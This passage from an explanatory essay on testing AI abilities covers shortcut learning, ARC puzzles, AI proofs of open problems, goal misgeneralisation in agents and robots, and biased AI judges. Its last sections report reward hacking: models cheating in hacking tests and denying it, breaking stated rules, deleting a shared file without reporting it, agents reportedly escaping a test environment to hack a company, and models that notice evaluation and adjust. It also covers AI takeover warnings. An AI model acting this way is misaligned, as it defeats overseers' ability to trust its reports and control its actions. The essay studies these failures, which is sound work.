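The stated rules are also only indirect evidence of how the models worked. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the grid matched the stated rule. But a model can state a method that fits its answer without having used it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku could when it described how it added numbers. The classifications also varied between runs. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, its stated rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54 to 56% of cases.

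A test that doesn't depend on explanations supports the same conclusion. The team took the original ARC puzzles, on which ConceptARC is based, and replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, but GPT-5.2's average accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the first version of ARC and from 23% to 15% on the harder second version. The model therefore relied partly on the digits, or at least on a familiar format. But it kept about four fifths of its score on the first version, so most of its success there didn't depend on the digits.

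Another weakness of the original puzzles is that they have been public since 2023. To address this, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new ones in *ConceptARC at Scale*, each with three examples and ten test grids. Eight open models averaged 54% accuracy on the old puzzles and 31% on the new. Scores may have dropped because the models had seen the old puzzles in training, but the new ones may also be harder. In the counting puzzles, for instance, the answer now appears as stripes laid over the original grid.

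The best of the eight models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the new puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Mondorf and colleagues treat this as a failure to apply rules consistently. A model that understood a rule but slipped on one grid in 20 would get all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so slips at that rate may explain some of the shortfall but not all of it. In many puzzles, the model probably found a rule that covered some of the test grids and not others.

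The number of examples seems to matter a great deal. A small network trained from scratch on three examples per puzzle got all ten grids right in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it got all ten right in 58%. Three examples often fit several rules, and the extra examples rule out most of the wrong rules. *PotARCin* (2026) instead tests a model's command of each rule in five ways, one of which is producing the output grid.

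### Proofs of open problems

Research mathematics provides equally strong evidence in the other direction. In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that those problems had known answers, but in 2026, AI began to solve many problems with no known answers.

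On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people with heavy help from AI, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the problems were solved completely and another 27% were solved in special cases. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never managed to rule out zeros in a strip of any fixed width.

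That proof is also available in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier steps. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem. For the zeta result, the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for error.

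A checked proof of an open problem rules out most of the ways in which a model can get a high score without the ability:

- Guessing can tell a model whether a conjecture is true, with a 50% chance of being right, but it can't produce a long chain of valid steps.
- There is no answer key that could have leaked into the training data. The exception is a problem that only seems to be open. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős were still listed as open years after someone had solved them. That can't have happened with the Riemann hypothesis.
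- There are no answer options or labels whose wording could give the answer away.
- A text that merely looks like a proof doesn't pass the checker.

The last point applies fully only to results with a complete Lean proof, which made up 42% of OpenAI's batch. For the others, readers have to find the mistakes. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 more.

Most of OpenAI's results also weren't lucky finds from searching through examples. A computer may refute a general statement by trying many cases until it finds a single counterexample, but only 21% of the results were counterexamples.

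The models may still have used shallow cues to decide what to try, such as a resemblance to a problem that a certain technique had solved. Mathematicians work this way too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes applying one favourite trick again and again. The same trick appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as they could be, and Sauer calls those solutions "deeply creative". Checking a proof doesn't show how the model found it, but a bad reason for trying a step doesn't invalidate the proof if the step is correct.

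These results show that the models can prove hard theorems, but not how reliably. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly 9% of them. A checker discards failed attempts, so the accepted proofs don't show how often the model was wrong. People also chose the problems, and Alpöge worked with the models on the Riemann hypothesis.

The proofs also aren't good evidence of the same models' other abilities. A mathematical problem contains all the information needed to solve it, and its rules never change. Reading an X-ray depends on perception and on how a hospital takes its pictures, and no program can check each step of a diagnosis. Developers can also use automatic checking to train a model on mathematics, which they can't do for most other work. A model that proves theorems may be good at reading X-rays too, but finding out would require testing it on X-rays.

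### Comparing models with people

People also use shallow cues. Students choose the odd-looking option in an exam, and crowd workers got 24% of the HANS sentence pairs wrong. If using a cue showed that a model lacked an ability, it would show the same about people.

This is a good objection to an argument that only identifies a cue, but not to one that also tests what happens when the cue is misleading. BERT and the crowd workers both made mistakes on HANS, but only BERT's depended on word overlap. Its accuracy collapsed when overlap was misleading, while the crowd workers' accuracy hardly changed.

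Whether a model reasons as people do and whether its ability is general are separate questions. Beger and colleagues accept that people might have used some of the same shortcuts if they had received the puzzles as digits, but reply that they are disputing others' use of scores on those digits as evidence of humanlike abstraction. That reply works for claims about humanlike abstraction, but a method can be general without resembling a person's, as with adding numbers by their remainders. Whether a rule still works when symbols replace the digits is better evidence about generality than whether a person would have thought of it.

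A model may also fail because of the test rather than because it lacks the ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability. Either can be present without the other. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need this distinction. For example, o3 solved 77% of the ConceptARC puzzles when it received them as text, but only 5.6% of the same puzzles when it received them as pictures without access to Python. The low score alone therefore doesn't show that o3 can't reason abstractly.

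Someone could explain away any failure by blaming the format, so that explanation has to be testable. If the format is the problem, the model should succeed with the same puzzle in another format, as o3 did. An experimenter can also add control items that use the strange format but don't require the ability being tested, such as asking the model to copy a grid from a picture. If the model can't copy the grid, its failure on the puzzle is not evidence about abstraction. KataGo's defeats are harder to blame on the test, because they came in legal games on an ordinary board.

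Comparisons between a model and people are fairest when both get the same material, instructions and number of attempts. Researchers should also measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. People solved 73% of the ConceptARC puzzles on their first attempt, even though the puzzles were meant to be easy for them.

### A worked test of one ability

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can judge employees' expense claims against a written policy. The model scores 92% on an existing benchmark in which half of the claims are allowed. The company then tests the model in six steps. All the figures in this example are invented.

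1. It writes down what it wants to establish and sets a pass mark. The model should handle English policies of up to one page, and should get both halves of at least 90% of the test pairs right.
2. It measures what the cues alone can achieve. It trains a simple classifier on the benchmark's claims without the policies, and also gives the model the claims alone, without mentioning that anything is missing. The model scores 74%, and the classifier does about as well. Most of the refused claims mention alcohol or first-class travel, which is an annotation artifact.
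3. People who have not seen the benchmark write 200 new claims and policies, and others check the answers.
4. The writers make a second version of each item, changing as few words of the policy as possible so that the correct answer is reversed. For a dinner that cost €35, they might lower the limit from €40 to €30. A pair counts only if the model gets both versions right.
5. They add controls. In some items, they change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the employee's name. They also ask the model to quote the relevant limit, to make sure that it can read the policy, and give all the pairs to experienced staff.
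6. They correct every score for chance.

The correction in the last step gives the share of the distance between guessing and a perfect score:

corrected score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

| Test | Score (%) | Chance (%) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 92 | 50 | 84 |
| Benchmark without the policies | 74 | 50 | 48 |
| New items, counted singly | 86 | 50 | 72 |
| New items, both versions right | 75 | 25 | 67 |

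Without the policies, the model's retained performance (R) is 48 / 84, or 57%, so its 92% on the benchmark was weak evidence that it could apply a policy. The pairs are much better evidence, because a model that ignored the policy would give the same answer to both versions and get no pairs right. This model gets 150 of the 200 pairs right, or 75%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

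The model gets both versions wrong in 6 pairs and exactly one wrong in 44. In each of those 44, it gives the same answer before and after the policy change. The simple classifier, which sees only the claim, predicts that answer in 37 of them, compared with about 22 expected by chance, so most of these errors seem to come from the cue.

The controls rule out some other explanations. The model quotes the right limit 99% of the time, and changing a name almost never changes its answer. The staff get 93% of the pairs right, so the pass mark is achievable.

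The company can conclude that the model usually applies the policy but falls well short of 90%, and is most likely to err when the policy allows a suspicious-looking claim or disallows an innocent-looking one. Before using the model on other companies' policies, it should make new pairs from those policies and pay someone to search for failures. The X-ray classifiers and KataGo both did well on the kind of material they had trained on.

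## Judging whether a model has learned the intended goal

In goal misgeneralisation, a model stays competent in a new situation but uses that competence to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a model if its behaviour amounts to doing a particular task well. They make no assumption about how the model works inside, so a goal in this sense need not be a wish or a plan.

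Three premises support the claim that good behaviour in training can't show which goal a model has learned:

1. Training constrains behaviour only in the situations it covers.
2. In those situations, the intended goal and a proxy, meaning a different goal that tends to go along with it, can call for the same behaviour.
3. Training may favour whichever of the two is easier to learn.

If a proxy and the intended goal call for the same behaviour throughout training, good behaviour during training is equally strong evidence that the model has learned either one. How easy the proxy is to learn matters only for the stronger claim that the model will probably learn it.

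### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. The player is an agent, a program that learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and gradually does more of what leads to reward.

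Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Collecting the coin and reaching the end had earned exactly the same reward in training, so more levels of the same kind would not have helped.

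The agent missed the coin much less often when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 levels if the total stayed the same. Placing it randomly in more levels reduced the misses further.

An agent that only runs to the right will still bump into some coins, so its success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured this on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

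| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.5 |
| Trained with the coin always at the end | 59.1 |
| Also pursues two candidate goals at once | 65.4 |
| Also pursues the candidate goal a person chose | 71.7 |

The trained agent's 59.1% is only 3.6 points better than the result of a program that ignores the coin, so it is weak evidence of partial success. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent gained those points by avoiding enemies and obstacles. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

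For the last two rows, their algorithm compared pictures from 50 of the changed levels with pictures from training and produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. In the last row, a person looked at a picture for each goal and picked the right one. The agent then practised on changed levels, using its own estimate of the reward. This is a real improvement, but the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates it, because the agent still missed 28% of the coins. Some of those misses may have been deaths rather than signs of a wrong goal. The method also needs examples of the new situation, which developers may not have in advance.

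Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept moving right. But the system's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The two parts of the system had learned different proxies, so a model may not always have a single goal.

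### Failing at a task and succeeding at the wrong one

The X-ray classifiers that had learned to recognise hospitals became unreliable at new ones. They had learned a capability shortcut, which makes a model fail when the cue is missing or misleading. The CoinRun agent had learned a goal shortcut, so it ran and jumped as well as before but towards the wrong place.

Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It received information about the penalties but kept following the bot. Its competence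 lowered its score, since doing nothing would have scored about zero.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to judge whether an agent is pursuing a goal or only following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. They compared the probability of a path τ under each explanation, written p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ) respectively. On a simple grid, paths towards a goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. The researchers generated these paths to illustrate each case, and they note that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

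The distinction is also less clear for classifiers. Someone could describe the X-ray network as failing to detect disease or as succeeding at detecting hospitals. The distinction matters more for systems that act, because they can do harm by competently carrying out the wrong task.

### Which goal training favours

Training removes behaviour that earns less reward, but it can also widen an initial gap between two goals that earn the same. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a simplified model that is a mixture of fixed policies, or rules for behaving. Policy i has a weight wᵢ, which is the chance that the model follows it, and earns an average reward rᵢ. A score ηᵢ determines the weight:

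wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηⱼ)

Training raises the average reward r̄ = Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ by changing each score at this rate:

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose a model starts with a 20% chance of going for the coin, a 30% chance of running right and a 50% chance of moving aimlessly. The first two policies earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0, so the average is 0.5. The scores then change as follows:

- Going for the coin: 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10
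- Running right: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15
- Moving aimlessly: 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25

The tendency to run right grows stronger relative to the tendency to go for the coin, although both earn the same reward. In a real network, policies also change during training, and a proxy may be stronger early on because the network can pick up its cue more easily.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a small language model with this structure by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice correctly answered school science questions labeled "Distribution: A" and refused those labeled "Distribution: B". Bob did the reverse. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions with label A.

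Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions with label B, it fell from 40% to zero because the model almost always answered as Alice, though it had not lost the ability to answer them. The researchers had planted this behaviour, so the experiment shows that training can succeed while behaviour elsewhere collapses, but not how often this happens by accident.

It's hard to predict which goal a model will learn more easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, matching the colour rather than the shape, in 89% of 102 cases. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), agents trained to reach objects such as red crosses in similar mazes tended to generalise by shape more than by colour.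 Both studies used convolutional networks, so the preference probably depends on the particular shapes and colours.

A proxy can also be easier to learn because it comes up more often. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When that ratio was reversed, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

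Brown and Young found some regularity in how goals generalise. They trained 108 agents on one or two goals in succession and tested every agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and for 90% of held-out pairs these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, and reversing the stages could change the outcome when the goals shared a feature. So even if behaviour in training doesn't identify a goal, knowing how a model was trained can narrow down the possibilities, at least for small agents in small mazes.

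### The dispute over texture bias

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They have argued about whether texture bias in image networks is evidence about goals.

In an argument that started from the maze with the yellow gem, an alignment researcher held that when two rules do equally well in training, the network learns the one that is simpler for the training process to find. A critic argued that the data matters more, citing texture bias as an example. The critic attributed that bias to the small random crops used in training and said that with more natural crops, networks reliably learn shapes, as people do. The researcher replied that the result always depends on both the data and the network's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to learn some rules rather than others. People and networks may share most of these biases, but the researcher did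 not think a shared preference for simple rules would be enough to produce the right goals.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's experiments partly support the critic. Changing how they presented the pictures made ResNet-50 rely much more on shape, but avoiding random crops had only a modest effect by itself. If data has this much influence, developers can correct an unwanted preference once they notice it.

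A second exchange was about whether such differences disappear in larger models. One participant pointed to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a network, as a sign that machine learning doesn't by default learn what people want, and said that networks rely too much on fine detail. Another replied that this was not true at scale, since a vision transformer with about 22 billion parameters had reached a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people. The first asked whether size alone was responsible, because researchers had also been changing training methods and designs to close this gap. The first participant added that even if the problem was solved, solving it had taken a decade or more, which might be too late if the first very powerful systems had learned the wrong values.

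A shape bias of 87% is weaker evidence of humanlike vision than it seems, because Doshi and colleagues found that training can raise shape bias without much improving recognition of how parts fit together. Texture bias is also weak evidence about goals, because a network that recognises cats by their fur isn't pursuing anything. It supports the claim that training can produce a rule that people would not use, but it doesn't show how often a model that acts in the world will learn the wrong goal.

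### More varied training and prior knowledge

When a proxy matches the intended goal in training, developers can separate the two by training on more varied situations. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a small world where shields protected them from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In longer episodes, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also experienced the world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

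Training examples have to vary in the right way. The 100,000 CoinRun levels had different layouts, but the coin was always in the same place. A small amount of the right variety may also not be enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

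Knowledge from earlier training can also make the intended goal easier to learn. An agent that starts from nothing has no reason to treat a coin as more important than a wall, but a language model has read a great deal about coins and can receive its goal as an instruction. Still, Shah and colleagues found a similar error in Gopher, an early language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of asking a user for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. Gopher handled one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known.

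### Robots that follow the view instead of the instruction

Vision-language-action models control robots based on camera images and an instruction in words. They build on models that have already learned about images and language from large amounts of data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues tested whether these models follow the instruction when something in the picture also indicates the task.

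Each model was trained on two simulated tasks that required picking up different bowls. Each task was always shown from its own camera angle, so the angle alone was enough to tell which bowl to pick up. The camera angles were then swapped. The table gives average results for the largest difference between the two angles.

| Model | Success, usual angle (%) | Success, swapped angle (%) | Went for the bowl that matched the angle (%) |
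|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 |
| π0.5 | 66 | 0 | 100 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 |

With the swapped angle, π0 reached for the wrong bowl almost every time. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, avoided this goal shortcut and never reached for the wrong bowl, but it completed the right task only 10% of the time. The measure of reaching records only which bowl the gripper was nearer to when it first closed, so it doesn't show whether the robot would have finished the wrong task.

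All the models learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine which of them followed the camera angle. Earlier training mattered, but starting from a stronger model did not necessarily make this shortcut less likely. When the researchers rebuilt SmolVLA around the vision-language model that scored best on benchmarks among those they tried, it often took the shortcut.

The researchers then developed a remedy that trains a small classifier to identify the task from the model's visual features, while training the visual part of the model to make this difficult. Because the visual signal keeps changing, the instruction becomes the more reliable guide to the task. The remedy raised π0's success rate with the swapped angle from 0% to 48%, eliminated its shortcuts, and barely changed its success rate with the usual angle. It was less reliable for π0.5, which still took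 the shortcut about 90% of the time in one of three training runs.

After this training, probes could still decode the task from the visual features, so the models had kept the information but mostly stopped using it.

The researchers also tested a real robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. In training, the cup's colour matched the side. When the researchers broke that link in testing, one version of SmolVLA followed the colour in 17.5% of trials. When a blue towel in the background had also indicated the side in training, the same version followed these cues in every trial. The model therefore took the shortcut much less often when the only cue was local than when the whole scene also changed, though the researchers trained only one copy of the model for each condition. The remedy eliminated the shortcut in both conditions.

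### Labels that sway AI judges

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. The reward itself can also depend on a superficial cue. Developers increasingly use language models to judge the quality of other models' answers. If they use these judgments for training, a model may learn to produce answers that the judge rates highly, whether or not they are good.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (February 2026), Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues asked six language models to choose the better of two answers. They used 100 pairs of explanations of factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They added invented labels after each pair, for example dating one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels and asked again.

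The table gives the results for stories. A figure of 71 means the first story's share of the verdicts was 71 percentage points higher when that story had the favoured label than when the other story did.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author | Human over AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 19 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 74 | 25 |
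| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 65 | 25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 46 | 11 |

The judges rarely mentioned these labels in explaining their verdicts on stories, and Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date. Labels for the author's gender had little effect (between −6 and +4 points across both datasets), as did labels for ethnicity. Yet Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts. A judge's explanation can therefore omit a cue that affected the verdict and mention one that had little effect.

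Some of the labels are partly relevant, since a careful person might also trust a scientific explanation from 2025 more than one from 1950. But a date is no evidence of whether a story is good, and the average effect was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18). All six judges are older models, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The researchers also didn't train any model on the verdicts, so the study shows a flaw that a model could learn to exploit during training, but doesn't show this happening.

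### Agents that game their graders

Most of the models in these experiments followed a rule that was too simple, but a model that understands its task deeply could also have the wrong goal. One example is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. The agent may need to understand the task very well to work out what its grader will miss.

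The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five models cheated in its tests of their hacking skills, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI counted any action that the rules prohibited or that went beyond the permitted scope, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that read the records may have missed some cases.

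The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. What a model writes is imperfect evidence of how it reached a decision, but a model that identifies a rule just before breaking it probably understood it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates for other models, including 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large among capable models suggest that capability alone doesn't determine whether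 an agent cheats.

It is sometimes unclear whether an agent's behavior reflects a wrong goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent may have put freeing up space ahead of the other team's work, or it may have failed to check whether anyone needed the file.

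A case from July 2026 is harder to explain as carelessness. According to InternetUA, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to a cybersecurity test. The same article mentions Anthropic research from August that found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. This gives some support to the view, quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. But a low rate of cheating on minor tasks is weaker evidence of good behaviour on important ones, because a model might behave differently when more is at stake.

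Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a much broader warning in Toronto in November 2026. He opened with the claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. Part of the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *Sock puppets*).

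The cheating rates support the part of the argument about grading, but they don't measure the chance of a takeover, which also depends on how capable AI systems become and how people respond. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that preventing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

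Detecting a wrong goal by testing may also become harder. Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's goal because the agent could not tell it was being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in another of the lectures that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. A model that does this could fetch the coin in every test and still run past it elsewhere.

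Barzdukas and colleagues built a simple version of such a model, using questions marked with a year. Training it on questions from 2025 improved its answers to those, but it still did badly on questions from 2026 and 2027. They then trained it on questions from 2026, and it improved on those too, but not on the ones from 2027.
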